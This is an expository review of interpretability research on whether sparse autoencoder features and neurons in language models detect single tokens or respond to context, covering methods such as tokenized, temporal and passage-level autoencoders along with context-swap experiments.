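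An autoencoder is not guaranteed to separate token from context. Suppose a corpus contains the words "bank" and "branch", each in texts about rivers and texts about finance, and the model's vector is always the sum of a word direction and a topic direction. One dictionary could have a feature for each word and each topic, with two features active at a time. Another could have a feature for each combination, such as "bank" in river text, with only one active at a time. Both have four features and rebuild every vector exactly, but only the first has features that detect a word regardless of topic. Sparsity favours the second, but the second grows much faster with the number of words and topics. With 100 of each, the first dictionary needs 200 features and the second needs 10,000.

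As in the GPT-2 runs described earlier, the outcome can vary even when only the random starting values change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred from one run to another. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's vectors but should not be read as a list of the features the model actually uses.

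### Why common words take up features

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that the usual training method favours word detectors for two reasons. First, a model's vector at a position is mostly similar to the one it would produce from the last few tokens alone. Second, some n-grams (short runs of tokens) are far more common than others. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, about 2,000 n-grams can each appear in the autoencoder's training data over a million times as often as a rare one.

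Training minimises the average error over all positions, so common cases count for more. Suppose the autoencoder has room for one more feature. A feature for a word that appears at 1% of positions might reduce the squared error by 2 each time, which lowers the average by 0.02. A feature for an unusual situation might reduce the error by 20, but if it applies at only one position in 10,000, it lowers the average by 0.002. Training therefore favours the word feature.

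Dooms and Wilhelm looked for signs of this in Joseph Bloom's public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the SAEs reconstructed the vectors of common tokens more accurately than those of rare ones, as the argument predicts. The effect was weaker for bigrams. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of the features reconstruct common unigrams and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. They also labelled the first 21 features in layer 8 by hand and found that 13 stood for a single token, such as "told" or "recipe", or for a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

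The estimates depend on what counts as a match. When Dooms and Wilhelm ran every token through the model by itself, 76% of the layer 8 features fired on at least one. Of those features, 39% also fired in longer text on the token that activated them most in isolation, and 66% fired in longer text on at least one of the tokens that activated them in isolation. A feature that matches may still depend on context, since a feature for "bank" could match even if it fired much more strongly in text about rivers.

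Experiments on untrained models offer some independent support. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The SAEs trained on the random copies still contained features that fire on one token or a few, and a language model could often describe these features about as accurately as those from the trained models. Token features can therefore arise from the text and the architecture alone. When the team gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the descriptions were little better than chance.

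However, Heap and colleagues found that the token entropy of features rose with depth in trained models, while the features of random models stayed token-specific. The training method can explain why token features exist, but not why they become less common in the later layers of trained models.

### Keeping only the last few tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm tested their first premise by removing most of the context. They recorded the model's vector at the end of a text, then ran the model on only the start-of-text marker and the last n tokens, and compared the two vectors. They kept the marker because many attention heads rely on it, and models behave strangely without it. In GPT-2 Small, using the last three tokens generally gave a good approximation of the full-text vector at every layer.

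The first test measured cosine similarity, which in GPT-2 is high even between unrelated words. A second test is more convincing because it compares tokens with each other. Dooms and Wilhelm took the final vector of each of about 38,000 prompts, all 128 tokens long, and searched the vectors of all single tokens for the most similar one. In more than 20% of cases, this was the vector of the prompt's own last token. The result held at every layer of every model tested, including Gemma 2B, where a random guess among roughly 256,000 tokens would almost never be right.

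So vectors deep in the network still strongly reflect the current token, but the model's predictions depend on much more than that token. In a forum post also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm point out that replacing a vector with its n-gram version would not preserve the model's predictions. The difference between the two vectors may be small and still contain most of what matters for predicting the next word.

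### Giving every token its own vector

If the current token predicts much of the vector, an autoencoder shouldn't need to spend features on it. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore add a lookup table with one learned vector per vocabulary token. For a model vector x at token t, their Tokenized SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

The last term is the only change. It works like the token tables used to predict activations, except that each entry is a whole vector. The features have to account for whatever differs between occurrences of a token.

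Each table entry starts from the vector the model produces when it reads only the start marker and the entry's token. Dooms and Wilhelm multiply this vector by 0.5 and also start the encoder at half strength, so that the table and the features each contribute part of the reconstruction from the beginning. Training then adjusts both. Each entry is updated only when its token appears, so the table needs a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the rest of the network. On a measure of how much of the original token vector remains, the entries settled at about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and 0.4 in the later layers tested in Pythia-1.4B.

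The encoder still receives the full vector, including the part that the table will supply, so researchers can compute a feature's activations without the table. But as a commenter on *Tokenized SAEs* pointed out, the encoder reads x and has to help rebuild x minus the table entry, so it must also learn what the table contains. The commenter suggested subtracting the entry before encoding.

Dooms and Wilhelm replied that the full vector might help the encoder predict features, but agreed that the idea was worth trying. They had already trained some autoencoders with the single-token directions removed from the encoder's input. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", each in the right context. Without the token directions, features like this tended not to fire directly, which made them harder to interpret. A feature can depend on both the context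 and the current token, so separating the two completely would break such a feature.

### What the table changed

Dooms and Wilhelm ran their main comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 features per autoencoder and about 300 million tokens of training text. The tokenized versions matched the ordinary ones' reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary ones' final scores 6 to 10 times faster.

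The team also trained autoencoders on a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the model's vectors with the reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose:

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The token table reduces the added loss by about three percentage points at each layer. This is a smaller share of the ordinary SAE's added loss in later layers, falling from 41% at layer 12 to 22% at layer 20. These autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few for full training, although the ordinary version showed no sign of catching up.

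The features also changed. When Dooms and Wilhelm ran every token by itself through the tokenized autoencoders for layer 8, fewer than 5% of features fired strongly on any token. They also applied the truncated-context test to individual features, running longer and longer endings of the prompt that activated a feature most until the feature reached 90% of its maximum activation. More features needed at least three tokens in the tokenized autoencoders than in an ordinary autoencoder trained the same way.

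However, most of the context these features need is nearby. Dooms and Wilhelm described about 25 features from one tokenized autoencoder. One follows the theme of a passage (film plots), and another fires when the current token has already appeared in the prompt. Most of the others respond to word fragments, pairs such as "shown that" and "found that", or patterns such as "in the" followed by any token. Once the table covers single tokens, the next most common patterns are short phrases, and the frequency argument applies to those too. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to n-grams, which would need an efficient way to store them.

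### Is the comparison fair?

The table holds one vector for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, about four times as many vectors as there are features, and it triples the autoencoder's size. An ordinary autoencoder with tens of thousands of extra features might improve just as much.

A commenter on *Tokenized SAEs* raised this, and Dooms and Wilhelm answered by comparing a tokenized autoencoder with about 6,000 features to an ordinary one with about 49,000. The tokenized one reconstructed better. But they had trained on only 130 million tokens, and the larger autoencoder was still improving slightly faster near the end. A bug in their earlier sweep of different sizes had also kept the tables at their starting values. The commenter proposed a stricter test, in which both versions would have about 56,000 vectors in total and train on 300 million tokens. The tokenized one would use one fewer active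 feature to make up for its table entry. Dooms and Wilhelm called the suggestion fair but didn't report a result in the discussion.

The extra table entry adds only about 3% to a count of around 30 active features, so it can't explain the 25% gain in sparsity by itself. The number of stored vectors is the more serious concern.

Another problem with the main comparison is that the tokenized autoencoder with a standard sparsity penalty never learned its table because of a human error. This doesn't affect the results for the other design, which keeps a fixed number of active features.

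The evidence on feature quality is even weaker. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five autoencoders by hand, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. They rated complexity from 1, for single tokens, to 5, for deep meaning. Adding a table raised the average from 1.1 to 2.9 in one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 in the other. But Bloom's public autoencoder, which has no table, scored 2.5. The autoencoders with tables therefore scored much higher than the team's own ordinary ones but at most half a point higher than Bloom's, and 20 features from each are too few to be sure of a difference that small.

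The tokenized autoencoders also had more dead features, which never fire. In layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% were dead, up to twice as many as in the ordinary version. If the 5% figure includes dead features in its total, it understates how token-based the working features are.

Dooms and Wilhelm also raised the objection that in a much wider autoencoder, it may not matter if some features represent single tokens. They replied that most researchers still work with around 25,000 features. Their own sweep partly supports the objection. In small ordinary autoencoders, up to 66% of features resembled a table entry, compared with about 25% in the one with 49,000 features. They also acknowledged that the method might fail on attention outputs, MLPs and transcoders, but said only that these were outside their scope.

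The learned table is useful evidence about the model even if the comparison is unfair. The table entry most similar to the last vector of a 128-token prompt belonged to the prompt's last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. With the original single-token vectors, the accuracy was 77% at layer 5 and 35% at layer 10. The current token is therefore easy to identify from GPT-2's vectors even late in the network, and ordinary SAEs with features for it are representing information that is present in those vectors.

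Similar tokens have similar entries. The median similarity between an entry and its nearest neighbour is 0.89. A later part of the model that reads from the entry for "9" may be reading a general direction for numbers, so even a table with one entry per token doesn't show that the model treats each token separately.

### Tying features to token embeddings

A training method can also push features towards tokens. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, add a term to the usual loss that pulls each feature's decoder vector d_i towards the closest token embedding w_v:

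loss = reconstruction error − λ × average over features of max_v cos(d_i, w_v)

Zhang and colleagues gave the autoencoder as many features as the model has tokens. After training, they named each feature after its closest token and counted the feature as aligned if its cosine similarity with that token's embedding was at least 0.8.

In GPT-2 Small, 89 to 94% of features were aligned in layers 0 to 10, and 68.5% were aligned in the last layer. In a standard sparse autoencoder of the same size, most similarities were between 0.1 and 0.2, and none reached 0.8. Yet both autoencoders explained the same share of the variance, 96.5% on average, and preserved the model's predictions equally well.

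In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of features were aligned at layer 0, but the method was unstable at the last layer. Zhang and colleagues used only the input embeddings as anchors. Llama's output matrix might suit later layers better, but they left this for future work. When they fixed the decoder vectors to be exactly the token embeddings, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average vector.

Almost every feature can move this close to a token without making the reconstruction worse, possibly because many of the aligned features contribute very little to it. Only 32 of the 50,257 features are active at each position, but the alignment rate covers the whole dictionary. Training can move a rarely used feature to a token embedding with almost no effect on the reconstruction. The rate would be more informative if it weighted each feature by how often it fires.

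Aligned features that fired in GPT-2 on the sentence "The cafe is located on Baker Street, just around the corner from the avenue" had names such as "location", "Street" and "corners". These names come from the decoder, and the extra loss term doesn't constrain the encoder, so a feature named "location" might fire on many words in descriptions of places. Zhang and colleagues warn that a token name is a starting point for inspecting a feature and doesn't explain it.

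If a decoder vector nearly matches GPT-2's embedding of "corner", projecting it onto the vocabulary will probably put "corner" and related tokens at the top of the list, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. A small change to the autoencoder's loss could therefore greatly increase the number of features with clear token lists, without any change to the language model.

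### Making features steady from token to token

A passage usually keeps its topic for many tokens, while the part of speech changes from word to word. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use this difference to separate the two kinds of information. They set aside 20% of the features as high-level features, which must reconstruct the vector as well as they can by themselves. The other 80% help reconstruct what is left.

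A further term in the loss applies only to the high-level group. If z_t is the list of their activations at position t, and s is cosine similarity, the main part of this term is

−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j)) ]

where j runs over all the sequences in the training batch. The term is small when the activations resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from other texts. The comparison with other texts is necessary because features that never changed at all would otherwise satisfy the requirement perfectly.

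Bhalla and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the share of variance explained was within 0.01 of that for ordinary versions. They then trained simple classifiers on the features of tokens from exam questions to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal autoencoders did much better than the ordinary ones on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The low-level features alone were enough to identify parts of speech, although the loss had no term for this.

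The team also varied the training method on Pythia-160m. The changes relative to the standard temporal autoencoder were:

| Variation | Variance explained | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token instead of the previous one | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put 50% of features in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
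| Put 10% of features in the high-level group | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise change directly, without comparing other texts | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last three columns show differences in accuracy for classifiers limited to five features. The first two variations make it much easier to tell which question a token came from and harder to tell its part of speech, while reconstruction quality hardly changes. This is direct evidence that reconstruction does not determine the balance between context and local grammar.

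Steady features don't necessarily represent meaning, though. Like the feature for passages about pets, a feature that stays active through a question about genetics may only be responding to words such as "gene" and "allele". The classifier for individual questions could also rely on words carried forward from earlier in the question. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features kept firing after the topic had changed. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context, but training that favours steady activations might also encourage this.

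In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis through statistics. An ordinary SAE's loss sums a separate sparsity penalty for each position, which they show amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that each position needs about the same number of features. Real vectors violate both assumptions. The number of dimensions they occupy grows as a text goes on, and the vectors at up to 500 earlier positions can account for as much as 80% of a vector's variance.

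That 80% overstates the role of meaning. A common word such as "the" will appear many times among 500 tokens, so its earlier vectors help predict its next one. Some of the fit is also due to chance. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture a quarter of the variance of an unrelated vector that varied equally in every direction. Lubana and colleagues include a baseline.

Their alternative first uses attention to predict as much of the vector as possible from earlier positions, then describes the remainder with sparse features. The Tokenized SAE does nearly the reverse, predicting part of the vector from the current token and leaving the rest to the features. Because the two methods remove different parts first, the Tokenized SAE's features mainly describe context, while the alternative's features mainly describe what is new at the current token.

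### Encoding whole passages

Wang and colleagues average the vectors over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and train the autoencoder on that average instead of on single tokens. In a 128-token passage, a word that appears once contributes only 1/128 of the average, while anything that stays constant throughout contributes fully. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average. The Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which the model processes separately so that no information can leak between them. The subject of a passage helps with that prediction much more than its exact wording does.

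In the blind test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features passed, compared with 17.2% of ordinary SAE features. Wang and colleagues also trained a temporal autoencoder on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and 16.8% of its features passed, no better than the ordinary SAE. This is compatible with the results of Bhalla and colleagues, because their classifiers measured how much information a set of features contains, while the blind test counts the features that stand for a stable concept. The temporal method also applies its extra requirement to only a fifth of its features.

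Passage features can also connect texts that share few words. Wang and colleagues tested how well each method could match a passage to another from the same document among 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, and the temporal autoencoder did so 64.1% of the time. The Mean-Chunk feature chosen for backtracking detected 66% of passages that described backtracking without cue words such as "wait", while the features chosen from the token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%.

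The backtracking test somewhat favours passage features. The team removed the words that had activated the token-level features, so those features were expected to score lower. The 66% is still informative, since the Mean-Chunk feature must be responding to something besides those words, perhaps the revised plan itself or other vocabulary common in stories about obstacles.

Chunk-level autoencoders show less about reconstruction than the other designs do. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in vectors averaged over each chunk, but it doesn't reconstruct the vector at any single token, and averaging removes much of the information about individual words. The token share of variance doesn't apply to a passage feature, because the feature has no separate activation at each token. A passage feature can show that the model's vectors contain information about whole passages, but not that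 an ordinary feature at one token represents that information.

### What a count of token features can show

These experiments suggest that the proportion of word detectors in a dictionary depends on the autoencoder as well as the language model. Dooms and Wilhelm reduced the proportion with a lookup table, and Zhang and colleagues moved most of a dictionary's features close to token embeddings. In both cases, reconstruction was as good as before or better. Liu and Deng's finding that about a quarter of Gemma's features are token-aligned therefore describes Gemma together with the autoencoders trained on it, and a different autoencoder could give a very different figure.

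The choice of autoencoder may also matter more for some words than for others. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares two families of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B by counting the layers in which the model needs a token's feature. The two families' counts were close for 93% of tokens from code and mathematics, but for only 29% of function words, the grammatical words that appear in almost every sentence. One explanation is that function words are common enough for each to be split across several features, and each autoencoder splits them differently.

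The model still limits what an autoencoder can find. Autoencoders with decoder vectors fixed to the token embeddings failed badly, and the version with a softer constraint was unstable at Llama's last layer. Comparing layers or models is therefore more informative than reporting a single percentage, as long as the training method stays the same and a random model serves as a control. The increase in token entropy with depth passes the random-model control, because Heap and colleagues didn't find it in random models.

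None of this affects the findings about neurons, which are part of the model itself. OPT's single-token neurons would be there whatever autoencoder someone trained. An SAE feature that detects a word shows that the word can be read from the model's vector at that point, but not that the model keeps the word separate from its context. Another autoencoder might represent the same vectors with features that combine the two.

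## Changing the context or changing the words

It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a unit responds to a word or to the text around it, because the two often occur together, as "Los" and "Angeles" do. Researchers can separate them by keeping a token and changing the text around it, or by keeping the meaning and changing the tokens. A unit that detects one word should keep firing after the first change and stop after the second, while a unit that represents a concept should fire as long as the concept is present, whichever words express it.

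### The same word in different text

Common words suit the first experiment because they appear in every kind of text. Bricken and colleagues found a feature in their one-layer model that fires mainly on "the" in mathematical writing, and another that fires on "<" in HTML. They call these token-in-context features. In one of their dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

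Treating "the" differently in each field helps a model predict the next word, because different nouns follow it. The feature for "the" in mathematics raises the scores of "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has narrower versions, including one for machine learning that raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that raises the scores of "quotient" and "subgroup". A general feature for "the" could only supply an average of these predictions.

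The size of the dictionary affects which features researchers find. In very small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found features that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries they found several "P" features, each for different contexts and with different effects on the output. They think the model distinguished these cases all along and the small dictionary merged them. If so, a feature can look like a word detector only because the dictionary is too small to separate its contexts.

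Single neurons can also be this specific. Some large models, trained with an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, have three neurons in their early layers for the token "die". One fires on it in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fires on the English verb.

A model can build such a neuron by combining a unit that detects the language with the embedding of the token. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) follows a neuron for German text through training and finds neurons in later layers that use it this way. To measure how much the model relied on the neuron, the researchers removed it and recorded the loss on common three-token German sequences. Early in training, the model could already predict many of these sequences, and removing the neuron made little difference. By the end, removing it more than doubled the loss,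 mostly through its effect on neurons in later layers. The neuron had appeared early, so a unit can respond to context long before the model depends on that unit.

### Neurons for French and for compound words

Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to a whole kind of text. They labelled passages by language, programming language or source, averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, and looked for the single neuron that best predicted the label. These averages can mislead, because a neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average in French passages. So they also recorded the activation on every token, and compared the same token inside and outside the target context. They found the neuron for "return" in Go code through this comparison.

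One neuron fires throughout French text and rarely elsewhere. To test whether models use neurons like this, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero at every position. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons and the effect was about 40 times smaller, so it may spread the same function across more neurons.

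The French neuron is not purely contextual, since it also fires on French names in text that isn't French. Conversely, many of the neurons for code don't fire in comments, although comments are part of the program. These exceptions make it hard to say which context a neuron represents. A similar problem came up with neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. The average activation on each token showed that most respond to anything about the sport, while the hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

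The team changed only one word of the context for the compound-word neurons described earlier, such as those for "social security". For each of the 21 compounds they tested, they found many neurons that separated the compound from the changed versions almost perfectly.

The compound-word neurons are mostly in early layers, and the neurons for languages and kinds of text are mostly in middle layers. Both kinds can respond differently to the same token when its surroundings change, but the compound-word neurons depend on one adjacent token, while the others depend on evidence that may be spread over a passage.

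### One word with two meanings

Words with several meanings allow a more careful version of the experiment. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 1,112 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, which is always a single token in GPT-2 Small. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and one about the space between someone's teeth, but the same meaning in the sentence about teeth and one about an open space in the jungle.

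For each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues take the model's vector at the target word and find the most active SAE feature. They then check whether this top feature is the same in both sentences of a pair. The surrounding words differ in every pair, even when the target word's meaning stays the same, so a dictionary whose top feature changed whenever the wording did would do badly on the same-meaning pairs.

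Recall is the fraction of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the fraction of different-meaning pairs with different top features. The benchmark also uses accuracy and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, some simple cases would score as follows:

| Behaviour of the top feature | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
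|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same for a given word | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Never the same | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same in a random half of pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partly follows the meaning | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

A dictionary of pure word detectors gets the same F1 score as one that partly follows the meaning. This matters for one of the main results, in which basic SAEs had a higher F1 than JumpReLU and TopK, two newer designs that reconstruct vectors more accurately with few active features. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily give features that separate meanings. That is plausible, but a dictionary could also score higher because more of its features are tied to single words.

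Specificity can't be raised in that way. It increased with depth, even though SAEs reconstruct deeper layers less accurately, and it was higher for attention outputs than for MLP outputs or the residual stream. We would expect both results if attention brings in the surrounding words and later layers use them to work out the meaning. However, specificity also rises if the top feature changes more often for any reason, so an increase is convincing only if recall doesn't fall by as much.

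The test is also harsh because it considers only the top feature. Suppose a feature for the word "space" is the strongest in both sentences, and the second strongest feature is about astronomy in one and about gaps in the other. The dictionary has separated the two meanings, but the benchmark counts the pair as a failure. By default, the team trained the SAEs on text from the same dataset as the test sentences. A dictionary trained on a general corpus may divide the meanings differently.

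### The same meaning in different words

Translating a text changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages, and that many respond to it in both text and images. Some also respond to both concrete and abstract forms of an idea, such as code with a security flaw and a general discussion of security flaws.

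In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 18 fires on words about coffee in an English passage and in its German and Japanese translations. It fires most strongly on words close to "coffee" and doesn't fire on some specialist terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema".

Interventions suggest that models use these shared features. For instance, researchers have found SAE features for grammatical number that several languages share, and activating a single plural feature makes the model predict plural verbs in different languages. This need not conflict with the finding of Verma and colleagues that language units often depend on script, because they studied units that are active mainly for one language, which excludes shared units.

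A feature that works across languages can still be explained by the current token alone. *From Input to Output* describes a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on the tokens "InThe" and "inthe", on Italian words for "in the" such as "nella", and on related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. It fires on these tokens when only the start-of-text marker precedes them. A table with one value per token would predict all of these activations, although describing the feature with a single word would be wrong.

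In most of the 45 public activation examples, this feature fires on the English word "the", and none of the examples contains any of the 22 tokens that activate it in isolation. The multilingual pattern appeared only when the system ran the entire vocabulary through the model.

Images are a stronger test than translations because they contain no text tokens. If a feature fires on photographs of a bridge and on text about it, a list of words can't fully explain when it fires. On text, though, the feature might still respond only to the bridge's name.

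### Describing a thing without naming it

A text can also express a concept without using any word for it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* uses such texts to test whether a concept has the same direction in the model's vectors in every context. The paper calls such a direction an invariant subspace.

Suppose a later part of the model reads a property from the vector h by taking the dot product of h with a fixed vector w. If the property has the same value in two texts, then w · h must be the same in both, so any difference between the two vectors must be at right angles to w. The shared direction thus follows from the assumption that the model reads the property linearly. This theoretical argument does not show whether the word for a concept produces a vector along the same direction as a description of it.

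To test this, the researchers wrote descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and compared them with the class word, in this case "France". For each attention head in Llama 3 8B, they measured how similar the output vector for the class word was to the average output vector for the descriptions. The class word was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries and 86.0% for cartoon characters.

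In the SAE comparison described earlier, "fish" shared 23 of its 32 strongest features with its descriptions, "birds" shared 22, "reptiles" 25 and "mammals" 15. These counts would be more informative if compared with the overlap between "fish" and descriptions of mammals, because some of the shared features may represent animals in general.

A further test used "Apple", which is both a fruit and a company. The researchers combined descriptions of fruits and companies and classified them by their similarity to the class words. Accuracy was 69% with one "Apple" class for both meanings and 65.7% with separate classes for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". They conclude that the vector for "Apple" contains both meanings. If that is right, a unit that responds only to the company meaning could fire on the word by itself, even if its main role is to detect texts about companies.

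The descriptions avoid the class word, but they still contain clues. One of the apple prompts is "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity". A model needs some knowledge to connect Newton with apples, but the word "fruit" is enough to rule out the company.

### Three coffee features and their contexts

The two experiments can give very different results for features with nearly the same label. Ronge and colleagues tested three features of Llama 3.1 8B whose labels, written by another language model, all mention coffee. They ran single words through the model, then short phrases containing the same words.

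| Label (shortened) | Layer | "coffee" by itself | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | Inactive | Fires on tokens after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |
| Coffee, its origins, effects and cultural significance | 17 | Weakly active | Fires most strongly near other mentions of coffee |
| Coffee and related terms | 18 | Active | Little effect, and "coffee" activates it even in a string of gibberish |

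The first label is the most misleading, because "coffee" activates the feature only in the right phrase, and "poison" in that phrase activates it too. The second feature fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", so an explanation based on the current token would miss what activates it. The third is close to a word detector, but it also fires on German and Japanese words for coffee, so a feature can generalize across languages while depending little on context.

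The labels also distinguished poorly between similar features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label particularly well, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the feature about cafés. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. The feature for drinks responded weakly to almost everything, which makes sense if it needs "cup of" or "drank" first.

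Some features depend on only part of a word. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned this feature down strongly on a prompt about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". They chose their examples by hand, so these cases show that labels can hide large differences in how much features depend on context, but not how often this happens.

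### A feature that needs "Despite"

*From Input to Output* describes a more extreme case, a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The paper's automated system placed each of 255,994 tokens directly after the start-of-text marker, and none activated the feature. It then placed "Despite" before each of 50,000 randomly sampled tokens, and four activated it. With "Despite" before every token in the vocabulary, 39 did. The tokens that activated it most strongly included "soundness" (9.75), "flawless" (9.06) and "reassurance" (6.75).

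These words all describe something good, and a sentence that begins "Despite its flawless" will probably then describe something bad. The feature may respond to a good quality when something bad is likely to follow. This is a guess from a few words, but replacing "Despite" with "Notwithstanding" or "Because of" could test it.

WeightLens, which describes features from a model's weights, would not describe this kind of feature, because it keeps only tokens that activate a feature by themselves. Features that no isolated token activates may be uncommon. The system ran follow-up scans for only five of 100 features, all in layer 18. But a feature that some isolated tokens activate can also depend on context, and a single scan without context can't detect that dependence.

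### Two words in two contexts

The scans of the "Despite" feature provide enough numbers for a small experiment that varies the word and the context together. It has four cells, one for each combination of two words and two contexts. Let a₁₁ be the activation on the first word in the first context, a₁₂ the activation on the first word in the second context, and a₂₁ and a₂₂ the same for the second word. Then

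token effect = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)/2 − (a₂₁ + a₂₂)/2

context effect = (a₁₁ + a₂₁)/2 − (a₁₂ + a₂₂)/2

interaction = (a₁₁ − a₁₂) − (a₂₁ − a₂₂)

The token effect is how much the activation changes with the word, averaged over the contexts, and the context effect is how much it changes with the context, averaged over the words. The interaction is how much more the context changes the activation for one word than for the other.

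In one example, the words are "soundness" and "reassurance", and each follows either "Despite" or only the start marker. After "Despite", the activation is 9.75 for "soundness" and 6.75 for "reassurance". After only the start marker, it is 0 for both. The token effect is 4.875 − 3.375 = 1.5, the context effect is 8.25 − 0 = 8.25, and the interaction is 9.75 − 6.75 = 3. The context evidently matters much more than the choice between these two words.

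The table adds a second pair of words for the same feature and the three imaginary units from the start. Unit A fires on every "bank", unit B fires on "bank" in river text, and unit C fires on "bank" or "shore" in river text. For these units, the words are "bank" and "shore", and the contexts are river text and other text.

| Unit and words | a₁₁ | a₁₂ | a₂₁ | a₂₂ | Token effect | Context effect | Interaction |
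|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unit C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "Despite" feature: "soundness", "reassurance" | 9.75 | 0 | 6.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.25 | 3 |
| "Despite" feature: "soundness", a token that never activates it | 9.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.875 | 4.875 | 9.75 |

Unlike the token share of variance, these effects don't depend on how often each word appears in each kind of text, because the experimenter fixes the mix of words and texts. Units A, B and C show three clearly different patterns.

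The result depends on the choice of words. With "reassurance" as the second word, the "Despite" feature looks similar to unit C, which responds to a context regardless of the word. More than 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary never activate the feature, and with one of those as the second word, it has the same pattern as unit B. The feature needs both "Despite" and one of a small set of words. An experiment with a single pair of words could support either description, so many words and contexts must be tested to learn much about a unit.

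An interaction can also come from the activation function. The earlier neuron adds 4 for "bank" and 2 for text about rivers, with a bias of −3. If "shore" adds nothing, the values before the activation function are 3 and 1 for "bank" with and without river text, and −1 and −3 for "shore". The interaction is (3 − 1) − (−1 + 3) = 0, because the contributions of the word and the context simply add up. The activation function turns the negative values into zero, which leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the interaction becomes 2. Researchers who want to know whether the model already treats "bank" differently in river text before the activation function should therefore calculate the effects from the values before it is applied.

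### Nearby words or meaning

A context effect shows that a unit's response depends on more than the current token, but it doesn't show that the unit represents meaning, because changing the context also changes the words. "Coffee from Africa" and "zebras from Africa" differ in one word, and the coffee feature may fire on "Africa" only because attention carries "coffee" forward. The neurons that Gibson described with a sum over neighbouring words would also show a strong context effect.

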